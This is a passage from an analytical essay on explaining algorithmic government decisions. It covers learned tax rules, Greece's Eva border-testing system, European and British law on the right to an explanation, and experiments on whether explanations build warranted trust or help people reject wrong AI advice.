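Some later systems make the tax rule readable by design. In a simulated economy called TaxAI, the government learns to set the parameters of explicit tax formulas. *Think, Speak, Decide* (2025), which uses TaxAI, gives the income tax on an income i as

T(i) = i − (1 − τ) × i^(1−ξ) / (1 − ξ)

where τ controls the general level of tax and ξ how steeply it rises with income. If ξ is zero, everyone pays the share τ. If τ is 0.2 and ξ is 0.5, a household with an income of 4 units pays 0.8, or 20%, and one with 16 units pays 9.6, or 60%. A household with 1 unit receives 0.6.

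The government in this version sets only five numbers: two for income tax, two for wealth tax and one for public spending. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a universal basic income that the government learns along with the taxes. A voter could debate five or six numbers more easily than 10,000 weights. But as with the neural network's tax schedules, being able to read the rule doesn't explain the learned policy that chooses its numbers each period.

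That policy could also be made readable, for example as a decision tree. In a doctoral thesis, Custode combined reinforcement learning with evolutionary methods, which repeatedly vary a set of candidates and keep the best. The resulting decision trees achieved scores competitive with the best existing ones and were much easier to interpret.

A decision tree might move a state to level 7 if more than 2% of its people are infected, a rule that is easier to discuss than a table of weights. A tree would avoid the ambiguity that comes from adding a constant to four weights, but it would still have the ambiguity about deaths. In Trott and colleagues' simulation, testing whether more than 10% of people have recovered is equivalent to testing whether more than 0.2% have died.

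Saulières describes methods that make the environment understandable instead of the policy. These methods come up less often in discussions of explainability, but they would suit learned economic policies well, since many doubts about the pandemic policy concern its simulation.

Researchers have also begun to use language models as planners. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes a simulated economy in which language models play the taxpayers and a language model adjusts the tax rates. Unlike a neural network that outputs only numbers, such a planner can give reasons for a new rate in ordinary sentences. Those reasons may be incomplete, because language models' explanations often omit what changed their answers, as in Young's experiments with hints. A finance ministry could test a stated reason by changing the relevant fact in the simulation and asking for the rate again. If the stated reason for raising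 the top rate is falling employment, the rate should be different when employment is steady.

All these planners ran in simulations. The review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* found no lockdown or mobility policy in practice that relied solely on reinforcement learning. It did find one system, Eva, that a government had used nationwide.

### Eva at the Greek border

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it expected about 42,000 households a day in the peak season and could test only roughly one arrival in six. Eva, the system that chose which travellers to test, ran at 40 ports of entry from 6 August to 30 October. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain how they designed it and why.

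Every household filled in a form at least a day before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and its members' age groups and genders. Eva sorted travellers into types, mostly by country, and estimated how common infection was in each type from the last two weeks of test results. The estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = [S₀ / (S₀ + n)] × typical rate + [n / (S₀ + n)] × observed rate

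Here n is the number of recent tests for the type, the typical rate is the average across all types, and S₀ determines how much weight the typical rate gets. Suppose the typical rate is 0.2% and S₀ is 300. If one country has 1 positive in 100 tests, its observed rate is 1%, but its estimate is ¾ × 0.2% + ¼ × 1% = 0.4%. A country with 27 positives in 2,700 tests has the same observed rate, but its estimate is 0.92% because it is based on more tests.

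Eva allocated tests by giving each traveller type an index that combined its estimated infection rate with the value of learning more about it, then repeatedly assigning a test to the type with the highest index. The index included the value of learning because testing only travellers from the riskiest places would catch the most infections that day but soon leave officials with no recent data about anywhere else, so they might miss a new outbreak. Results took a day or two to come back from the laboratory, so after each assignment Eva accounted for the information the pending result would probably provide.

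This last step mattered to officials as well as statistically. Bastani and colleagues calculated that without it, on 1 September, Eva would have tested more than half of the travellers from a country with about 0.5 infections per thousand, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.9 per thousand. With the step, Eva tested almost everyone from the riskier country and few from the safer one. Officials would have had good reason to question the allocation made without it.

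In August and September, Eva found about 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. It found between 1.3 and 1.5 times as many as policies that chose travellers by their country's published case, death or positivity rates would have. In October, its advantage over random testing fell to 1.36 times. These comparisons are based on calculations of what the other policies would have found, not on a trial, and they measure infections found at the border rather than the course of the epidemic. Fair Observer reported that Greece imposed a second lockdown in November after a spike in cases.

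### What Eva's designers mean by interpretable

Bastani and colleagues had to persuade officials who mostly had no technical training, and they wanted epidemiologists to be able to correct any part of the system. They therefore chose one precise property, perturbation monotonicity, that they thought an interpretable estimate should have. It requires that adding one positive test to the data, with nothing else changed, does not lower any type's estimated infection rate.

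Bastani and colleagues then showed that a popular black-box method doesn't have this property. They trained a gradient boosted machine, which combines many small decision trees, on 67,154 records from Eva, then added one invented positive case from one country and trained it again. The estimate for a second country fell by 81%, and the estimate for a third rose by 504%. The second country's original rate had been above 3%, high enough for officials to discuss new travel rules. The paper doesn't report how much the estimates would move if the model were retrained on the same data, so random variation in training may explain some of the change, though that would also be hard to justify to a diplomat.

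The simplest estimate, the share of recent tests that were positive, has the property but is too noisy. Its typical error was at least 1.8 percentage points, while the typical infection rate was 0.2%. By one measure, it was worse than assuming that nobody was infected. Eva's weighted average is less noisy, and Bastani and colleagues proved that it has the property when the number of types is very large. But with the roughly 170 countries in the data, an estimate could still fall slightly after a positive test elsewhere.

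Like the actuaries' requirement that premiums rise with worse claims records, this property reflects what experts in the field expect. It doesn't by itself make a model interpretable, since a model that always answered zero would have it, and so could a neural network that nobody understood. But people can test for it, and it rules out behaviour that officials couldn't have defended. The designers compared Eva with the black box on stability but not accuracy, so it is unknown how much performance they gave up, as it is for the log-linear pandemic policy.

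They also kept the number of types small. The forms allowed for more than 500,000 combinations of age, gender and region, but Eva created a new type only when a group's test results differed clearly from those for its country. That summer, this happened for a handful of regions and never for an age group or gender. Public health officials could therefore compare each estimate with what they knew about the place from other sources.

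Officials saw the results on two charts. One showed the estimated infection rate for each type of traveller, with a range of uncertainty, and the other showed how many travellers of that type Eva would test. Some officials had thought it wasteful to test people from places with moderate rates. The first chart helped Bastani and colleagues explain that a wide range might hide a serious risk. This answered the officials' objection without requiring them to understand the index.

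Eva's designers, Bastani and colleagues, also handled the conflict between health and money differently from Trott and colleagues, who inferred the value of α from past decisions. When Eva's designers planned which laboratories would serve which ports, officials were unwilling or unable to say how much detecting one more infection was worth. The designers built a tool that showed the officials several plans, with the transport routes and expected detections for each, and let them choose. The densest plan had 43 routes and the sparsest 31, and the extra routes found only slightly more infections.

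Bastani and colleagues say that transparency was crucial for gaining the officials' trust. This is first-hand testimony, but they didn't compare the officials' response with the response to an opaque system. All the explanations they describe were for officials and experts. A traveller who wanted to know why she had to take a test would have needed a different explanation. It could have been a short statement that many people from her region had recently tested positive, or that too few had been tested for anyone to know how common infection was.

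Officials also had evidence about Eva that didn't depend on any explanation. It made predictions about the next travellers to arrive, and new test results showed within two days whether they were roughly right. Nobody has checked the simulated governors' policy this way. Doing so would have been hard even if a state had adopted it, because restrictions take about a month to affect infections in the simulation, and nobody could have observed what would have happened in the same state under different rules.

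## What explanation must a public authority give?

Many countries require public authorities to give reasons for their decisions, because people can't avoid an authority's powers by going elsewhere. A company can often turn a customer away without saying why, but the customer can try another company. Reasons let the person affected spot a mistake and contest it, let a court check that officials kept within the law, and let voters judge how officials use their powers. The duty has exceptions. English common law, for instance, has no general duty to give reasons, though statutes and fairness often require them.

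These readers usually need different reasons. Suppose a clerk recorded the refused tenant's income as £1,500 when it was £1,380. If the city shows the tenant the figures it used, she can see the error. Her correct score is 400 − 345 + 50 = 105, which is enough for the grant. A judge might ask whether any law allows the city to take children into account. Voters might want to know how many evictions the grants prevent and at what cost, which a refusal letter would not include.

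### The general rule and the individual decision

In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that Denver had to give landowners a hearing before charging each of them a share of the cost of paving a street. In 1915 it held that property owners had no right to a hearing when Colorado officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. The paving charge depended on facts about each plot, while the increase applied to everyone, and people who disliked it could put political pressure on the officials. These cases were about hearings, but most of the duties to explain discussed below also concern decisions about one person.

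Learned policies can produce general rules, such as a tax schedule or a state's restriction level, and individual decisions, such as refusing one tenant a grant or choosing one traveller for a test at the Greek border.

A justification can be enough for a general rule even if it doesn't describe how anyone arrived at it. When a parliament enacts a tax schedule, its members give their reasons in debate, and it matters little whether the idea came from an economist, another country or a neural network. A government could defend the seven fixed rates of the Camelback schedule by pointing to how well they performed. But the tenant needs to know the reasons the city acted on, because she can't determine from other reasons, however good, whether it treated her lawfully.

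This defence of a general rule works only if somebody adopted the rule. If a network reset the tax rates every year and they took effect without a vote, nobody would have given reasons for them. The French constitution would prevent this, because it requires tax rates to be set by statute. A state that used the simulated governors' pandemic policy might have to tell a court that it had imposed level 7 instead of level 5 because of a random draw.

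Public authorities can also use machine learning to inform a general rule that officials choose themselves. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, studied models that estimate how a policy's effects differ from person to person, using a hypothetical change to Australia's school leaving age as their example. They distinguish the transparency that helps analysts understand the evidence from the transparency owed to people who will live under the policy. Because a minister interprets the model's estimates and then decides, the public needs an account of the minister's reasoning as well as of the model. In their example, replacing the model with one simple enough for people to read increased the error unacceptably, so it wasn't a good solution.

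Governments don't meet a high standard for ordinary rules either. Rehill and Biddle cite a 2021 report by Britain's National Audit Office, which found that 8% of government spending had robust evaluation and 64% had none. A learned tax schedule with a published objective, simulation and test results could give voters more to examine than many existing policies do.

### French limits on algorithms that change their own rules

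In 2018 the French parliament let public authorities make more kinds of individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court. They argued that some algorithms revise their own rules as they learn, so an authority wouldn't know which rules had produced a decision and couldn't publish them in advance.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld the provision, on the understanding that the algorithm would apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined beforehand. It also relied on several safeguards:

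- The decision must state that the authority used an algorithm, and the person can ask for its main characteristics.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which must then decide without relying exclusively on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

If disclosing how an algorithm works would reveal a legally protected secret, the authority may not let the algorithm decide alone. The authority must also have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and intelligibly how the algorithm handled her case. The Conseil concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

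The rent formula could meet these conditions, but not if it retrained itself every month and each new version went straight into use. The ruling would seem to allow officials to retrain it once a year if they checked each new version before adopting it. However, the Conseil didn't discuss rules that come from training and then stay fixed. Although officials chose the reward and the eviction records, training produced the 50 points per child. The city could probably say it had "defined" that rule if officials had examined and adopted the formula, but it would have more trouble saying so about a million weights that nobody could read.

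It is also unclear how much officials must understand before they validate a model. Testing a neural network's accuracy is a form of control, but it wouldn't enable them to explain one person's case in detail. They would need a post-hoc explanation for that, and the Conseil didn't consider how faithful that explanation has to be.

France's administrative code is more specific about what people can request. The items include the data and their source, the operations carried out, how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, and the parameters as applied to the person's case, with their weights where appropriate. This takes a few lines for the rent formula, but for a large network, following the list literally would again mean providing the printout of weights.

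### A simple model that nobody could check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication") to look for tax and benefit fraud. It linked files from several agencies and could draw on 17 categories of data. Each risk indicator earned points, with more points for less probable ones, and a total above a fixed cut-off produced a potential hit. One example from the legislative history was a person with several lock-up garages who registered multiple vehicles in a short time. After analysts checked it, a hit could become a risk report, which could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

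The government's legal advisers had warned that an authority can't properly justify decisions based partly on a self-learning system, because its officials don't understand why the system has found a link. The government replied that SyRI wasn't self-learning and only compared existing facts with a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court (2020) assumed that SyRI didn't use deep learning at the time. But it couldn't check the government's description, because the government had kept the model and its indicators secret to prevent people from adjusting their behaviour to them.

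If the government was right, SyRI may have been simple enough to serve as its own explanation, but nobody outside the government could see it. The Hague District Court called the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" in its summary of the judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), and held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the Convention.

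The Hague District Court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a SyRI risk report. It was equally concerned about people whose data had produced no report, because they couldn't know whether officials had processed their data on correct grounds. No one could check whether the model discriminated, either. The government had used SyRI only in areas it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would make links based on poverty or an immigrant background. The analysts' check for false hits did not remove the court's concern, because the final selection was secret too.

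According to a University of Antwerp summary, the judgment requires any law that authorises machine learning to give citizens verifiable insight into the algorithm and its risk factors. The ruling is slightly less strict, because the court left open the possibility that other legal safeguards could compensate for a lack of insight, though it didn't specify which would be enough. The court also objected to the amount of data and the lack of prior independent review. The government decided not to appeal but intended to keep exploring risk models, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*.

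A city could let people check the rent formula by publishing it. Publishing a neural network's weights would be of little use to most tenants, but independent experts could run the network on test cases and compare its decisions for different groups. Whether a court would accept their report as a compensating safeguard is an open question.

### The procedure that the authority actually applied

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in its non-binding introductory recitals, and scholars disputed for years whether the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), recognising "a genuine right to an explanation".

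The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet said only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The Austrian court also noted that the information she received suggested she was creditworthy, although the assessment had found that she was not.

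An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed much more, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was true.

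The Court of Justice of the European Union required the explanation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can express her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse its operator from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

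The case was about a private company, but the GDPR also applies to public authorities. If the city were in the EU, it could tell the tenant which three facts it used and that she would have got the rent grant with an income of £1,400. It could give the same kind of answer for a network with 300 inputs by running the network again with a lower income. But it couldn't rely on a readable imitation that disagreed with the network about her, because the imitation wasn't what the city had actually applied.

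Under this ruling, even an accurate printout of a million weights isn't an adequate explanation. So the Court requires explanations to be both faithful and intelligible, but it doesn't say how to measure either.

CK still could not tell whether a short explanation was true, and checking it might require other people's data or a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that the company must give such material to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

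### When an official makes the final decision

The GDPR right applies to decisions made solely by automated means. An authority might therefore try to avoid it by having an official sign each decision. The Court of Justice had already made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

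Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further by entitling people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even when a human is involved in the decision. The body that uses the system, not its supplier, must give the explanation. The article covers only certain high-risk systems and decisions with significant adverse effects on a person, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

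It is uncertain whether a tenant could enforce Article 86 of the EU AI Act before December 2027. Under *Article 113*, as amended, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force six days earlier and postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. For systems like the rent policy, these now begin on 2 December 2027. The amending law didn't postpone Article 86, so on a literal reading that article already applies. But it delayed both the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the supplier's duty to give users the information they need to explain a system.

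The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits, which would cover the rent grant. It also includes assessing the health risk posed by people entering a country, which would probably cover a system like Eva. It is unclear whether a compulsory test would affect a traveller seriously enough to trigger Article 86. Setting a tax schedule isn't on the list, and in any case Article 86 concerns decisions about individuals.

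British law has the gap that Article 86 is meant to fill. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions made solely by automated means. People must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. But *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) points out that these safeguards don't apply if an official is meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. If a caseworker considers the tenant's file and follows the policy's recommendation, the tenant loses her rights under Article 22C. She may need an explanation just as much, since the caseworker may not know why the policy recommended a refusal.

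Huq thinks that an older duty could partly fill this gap. Officials must take reasonable steps to obtain the information a decision requires, a rule established by a case from the 1970s. A British education minister had ordered the council in Tameside to carry out a plan for comprehensive schools, which the council's newly elected majority had dropped. The minister doubted that the council could choose pupils for its grammar schools in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without them. Lord Diplock concluded that the minister hadn't adequately informed himself.

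Huq argues that an official who relies on AI should therefore inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more the official relies on the system, the more inquiry would be needed. For the rent grant, the caseworker or the city might need to know how often the policy is wrong about tenants like this one and whether anyone has tested it on recent applications.

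This duty may improve decisions, but it doesn't give the tenant an explanation. It is also hard to enforce, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests stricter review where important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the more officials rely on an AI system, the more they need information about it to decide rationally. That is plausible where the city has no evidence about its policy, but if it has one weak test report, a judge applying the existing standard might well defer to the city.

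Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, and sorts them into four levels of impact. Under the original 2019 version, a department could explain a level I system's common results on an FAQ web page. At level II, people could request an explanation of a refusal, and at levels III and IV the explanation had to come with the refusal. The directive called for a "meaningful explanation" at every level. Explanations were easier to get at higher levels, but they didn't have to be more faithful or more detailed.

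### Several standards and no general definition

The table compares the explanation each of these laws or rulings requires.

| Source | Audience | Standard | Does it apply if an official decides with AI's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French ruling of 2018 | Person affected, and a judge if she sues | Detailed, intelligible account of how the algorithm handled her case | The ruling concerns decisions by algorithm alone, but the duty to disclose on request is wider |
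| SyRI judgment | Everyone whose data the system uses, and the courts | Verifiable insight into the model, or other safeguards | Yes |
| GDPR, as interpreted in 2025 | Person affected, with protected material going to a court or regulator | Concise account of the procedure and principles actually applied | Only if the automated score largely determines the outcome |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes |
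| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Person affected | Information about the decision | Not if the official's involvement is meaningful |
| Canadian directive (2019 version) | People who use the service | Meaningful explanation, easier to obtain as impact rises | Yes |

None of these texts gives a general definition of explainability that would separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones, and the same letter could satisfy one text and fail another. Suppose the city writes to the tenant that it considered her rent, income and children, and that she would have got the grant with an income of £1,400. This may well be enough under the GDPR. In France she could also ask for the weights. Under the reasoning in the SyRI judgment, the letter wouldn't be enough if the model was secret, because she couldn't check whether the explanation was true.

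A city subject to both French law, which requires detail, and the GDPR, which requires concision, could send a short letter and attach the calculation. This would be harder if the city used a neural network, because it may be impossible to write a detailed account that a tenant can follow.

The law therefore determines what explanation is acceptable for particular kinds of decision, which partly supports Trott and colleagues' claim that explanations are specific to a domain. Some rules apply to only one domain, such as the American requirement that lenders give specific reasons for refusing credit. But most of the European rules apply to housing, tax and health alike. They depend on whether the decision concerns one person, how seriously it affects that person, and how much of it was automated. Two tenants may therefore have different rights if a caseworker read only one of their files.

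### Explanations that don't help anyone object

An authority can comply with the wording of these laws and still leave a person unable to challenge its decision. The tenant might want to argue that the city has the wrong figures, that it shouldn't count children, that the policy disadvantages an ethnic group, or that her case is exceptional because she is about to lose her job. Telling her that she would have got the grant with an income of £1,400 helps her check the figures but does very little to support the other three arguments.

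With post-hoc explanations, the authority can also choose among several true ones. Suppose that a neural network would have approved the tenant if her income had been £100 lower, or if she had lived in the next district. The city could accurately cite only her income, and she would not learn from the letter that her address had also counted against her. A list of feature attributions could also be accepted as the "main elements" of a decision, although Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such a list may not reliably indicate what would change the outcome.

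Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a broader version of this criticism in 2017. They argued that people harmed by an algorithm usually want something done about the harm rather than an account of how the algorithm works, and that a right to an explanation is probably the wrong remedy. They thought auditors who examine a system's inputs and outputs from outside might achieve more.

One reply is that the Court of Justice of the European Union linked the right to an explanation with its purpose. If that purpose is to let a person contest a decision, an explanation that leaves her unable to do so is inadequate, even if it is technically correct. The tenant's lawyer could use this argument against the letter that omitted the tenant's address, since the Court also requires that she be able to understand which of her data the city used. The argument is weaker against an honest letter that lists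 all the data and adds one counterfactual, because the Court indicated that such an explanation may be enough, even though it wouldn't show her whether the policy discriminates.

A better reply is that she can sometimes challenge the decision without understanding the model. In France she can appeal, and an official then has to reconsider her case. She can tell that official about her job without knowing anything about the model's weights. This protects her only if the official really does reconsider. The Conseil constitutionnel ruled out relying exclusively on the algorithm, but the official may still consult its score and might simply confirm it.

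Reconsidering one case also won't reveal discrimination across thousands of cases. Finding it requires comparing the policy's decisions for different groups, and a single tenant doesn't have the data to do that. The expert in CK's case wanted her to receive other people's scores, but only so that she could check the explanation of her own. A regulator or an independent auditor is better able to make the wider comparison, provided that the law gives them access to the system and gives the tenant a way to ask them to examine it.

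## Do explanations make a government's algorithm more trusted, and should they?

An authority may explain its decisions to win people's trust as well as to comply with the law. Trott and colleagues linked explainability to trust without saying whether they meant that people won't trust an unexplained policy or that people shouldn't. Experiments can test the first claim, but the second depends on what makes trust reasonable.

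### Trust and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a bad system as easily as a good one. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2020) say that a person trusts an AI system if she believes it can keep to a contract and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. The contract is whatever she expects the system to do, so she can trust it in one respect and not in another. The refused tenant might trust the rent policy to add up her score correctly but not to treat families fairly.

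Warranted trust is reliance that the system's actual performance justifies. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system worse could reduce that trust.

Suppose a clerk mistypes the rent formula, and each child now counts for 5 points instead of 50. A letter saying that the city carefully weighs rent, income and family size would read the same as before, so any trust it creates is unwarranted. A letter that sets out the calculation would show the 5, and anyone who knew the published rule could spot the mistake and rightly trust the policy less.

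Trust can also be right by luck. A tenant who believes every letter with the city's crest will be right whenever the policy happens to be good. Her trust is then appropriate but not warranted, in the terms used in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023).

An explanation can raise trust even if nobody reads it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm when they don't, which can lead them to rely on it without good reason. A link on the city's website labelled "How we decide" might have this effect whatever the page said.

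### Experiments with citizens

Governments can be open about an algorithm by letting outsiders inspect it or by explaining its decisions to the people affected. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared the two in scenarios about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm had a stronger effect on trust than making it accessible, and some of the added trust extended to the human official. But the effects differed between scenarios.

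Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China. FORRT's atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed. Explanations again raised trust, but accessibility mattered too.

Two Dutch experiments concerned a police system that makes recommendations to citizens. According to *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), any form of explanation strengthened people's trust and their trusting behaviour. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the work, reports that the type of explanation made little difference. In the second experiment, with 1,005 participants, telling people what else they could do had a small further effect.

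The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, regardless of the explanation's content. If so, much of the added trust is probably unwarranted, since a government with a bad algorithm can make the same effort. The effort might still be weak evidence of quality, because officials who take the trouble to explain a system may also be more likely to check it.

A larger survey experiment found smaller effects. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) asked nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about algorithms in areas such as health, finance and public services. Each person judged six systems. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description modestly increased people's willingness to let the systems decide. Most of this increase came from warmer attitudes towards the systems, and less of it came from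 changes in what people believed about them. People still worried about privacy.

Transparency may affect officials' views of an algorithm more than the public's. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) describes experiments with 842 senior Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens on the use of algorithms in child protection. Transparency and leaving discretion to a human each made decisions seem more legitimate to both groups, but both effects were larger among the administrators. A government that judged public opinion by its officials' reactions could therefore overestimate the effect of transparency.

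People also trust algorithms that nobody has explained to them. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) reports experiments on forecasts of political events and of whether offenders would reoffend. Participants trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice, even when they knew very little about the algorithm or had read that humans did just as well. Several features that worry scholars mattered little to them.

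Drawing attention to opacity can lower trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave 1,201 people in the UK short descriptions of how officials handled taxes, welfare benefits or bail, either with or without AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that people couldn't understand the AI's decisions, couldn't challenge them, or couldn't easily go back to human officials. The result doesn't show that an explanation would restore either.

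General information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues, described in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). People's existing trust in government and concerns about privacy predicted their answers better. Such information does not explain any particular decision, which may be why it had less effect than the explanations in the Dutch experiments.

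In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies, not limited to government, and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it means that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. In policy work, Amarasinghe and colleagues mention other influences on trust, such as the stability of a model's predictions, its users' training, and whether those users helped to build it.

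None of these findings shows that the added trust is warranted. To test that, researchers would have to vary the quality of the algorithm as well as the explanation, and see whether explanations raised trust in the good algorithm and lowered it in the bad one. Experiments on AI advice come closer, because they record what people do when the AI is wrong.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

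A caseworker who reviews the rent policy's recommendations should follow the correct ones and overrule the others. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking 240 people whether used cars were appropriately priced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw written explanations. Some saw the system's separate assessments of each car's photographs and of its technical specifications, which agreed for some cars and conflicted for others.

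| Added to the advice | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate assessments that agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Separate assessments that conflicted | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Explanations made people follow correct advice more often but didn't help them reject wrong advice, since the small fall from 40.0% to 37.7% could be due to chance. Overall, explanations raised the share of correct decisions from about 62% to about 65%. Someone who followed every recommendation without reading the explanations would have got 75% right. When an AI system is better than its users, anything that makes them follow its advice more often will improve their results, whether or not they understand it better.

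More worryingly, agreement between the separate assessments made people miss more of the AI's errors. Agreement was no sign that the advice was correct, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or conflicted. Both assessments also came from the same underlying model, so they were less independent than they looked. A minister could make the same mistake if told that a simulation and a neural network trained in it both favour a lockdown.

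Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, which would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But compared with AI advice alone, explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 54th percentile.

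Even that estimate may be too high. In studies with a high risk of bias, for example because they excluded participants after the fact, explanations added 0.28 standard deviations. In studies with a low risk, they added 0.05, which could be due to chance. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Longer explanations in fluent prose may not help either. In an experiment in *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI's advice.

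*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports exceptions from experiments in which experts did real tasks from their jobs. In a manufacturing task, adding heatmaps to the AI's predictions cut the median error rate to a fifth. A worker can check whether the AI is right by looking at the parts of the image that the heatmap highlights. An explanation of a car's price is harder to check, because the buyer has no independent way to find out what the car is worth.

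Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2022) found that explanations and experience together seemed to help decision-makers spot an algorithm's wrong suggestions, though even experienced people missed some.

Most experiments give people little chance to gain experience. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 74 studies that compared people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. Only ten studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, it did better by 0.30, although the margin of error includes zero.

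None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, so some other difference between them may explain this pattern. If feedback is the cause, explanations should help most where people soon learn whether they were right. The Greek officials who used Eva had test results within two days, but a caseworker who follows the rent policy's advice and refuses a tenant may never learn what happened to the tenant.

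### Could a good record be enough?

People in experiments by Kennedy and colleagues trusted algorithms they knew little about, so people don't need an explanation to trust an algorithm. They might still need one for that trust to be warranted.

Lipton argued in 2016 that if trusting a model just means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability adds nothing. Such trust can pass Jacovi and colleagues' causal test. If an independent auditor published the rent policy's error rate every year, people could trust the policy without knowing the formula, and they would trust it less if the error rate rose. Doshi-Velez and Kim apply the same idea when they exempt systems with a long record of working well, such as aircraft collision avoidance, from the need for explanation.

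Lipton also recognised that accuracy might not be enough. A model that forecasts crime may be accurate by the measure used in training and still send too many police to the same neighbourhoods, because that measure ignores the effects of policing. Which cases a model gets wrong can also matter. If the rent policy made few errors overall but most of them affected tenants with irregular wages, those tenants would have good reason to distrust it.

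A defender of opaque models can reply that these are reasons for better tests. Without reading the model, an auditor can count errors separately for tenants with irregular wages. But this works only for problems that someone has thought to test for.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2019 that American public law requires agencies to give adequate reasons for what they do, but not to account for every step of an algorithm's calculations. They thought an agency could meet this requirement by disclosing the goal it gave the algorithm, describing the data and the general method, and showing that it had tested the results. Similarly, doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

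European courts have asked for more than this when an algorithm decides about one person. Even where Coglianese and Lehr are right about the law, the law sets only a minimum. A court may find an agency's reasons adequate without deciding that the algorithm works well, so people may still be unwise to trust a lawful policy. Coglianese and Lehr's argument also depends on the agency having good test results to show.

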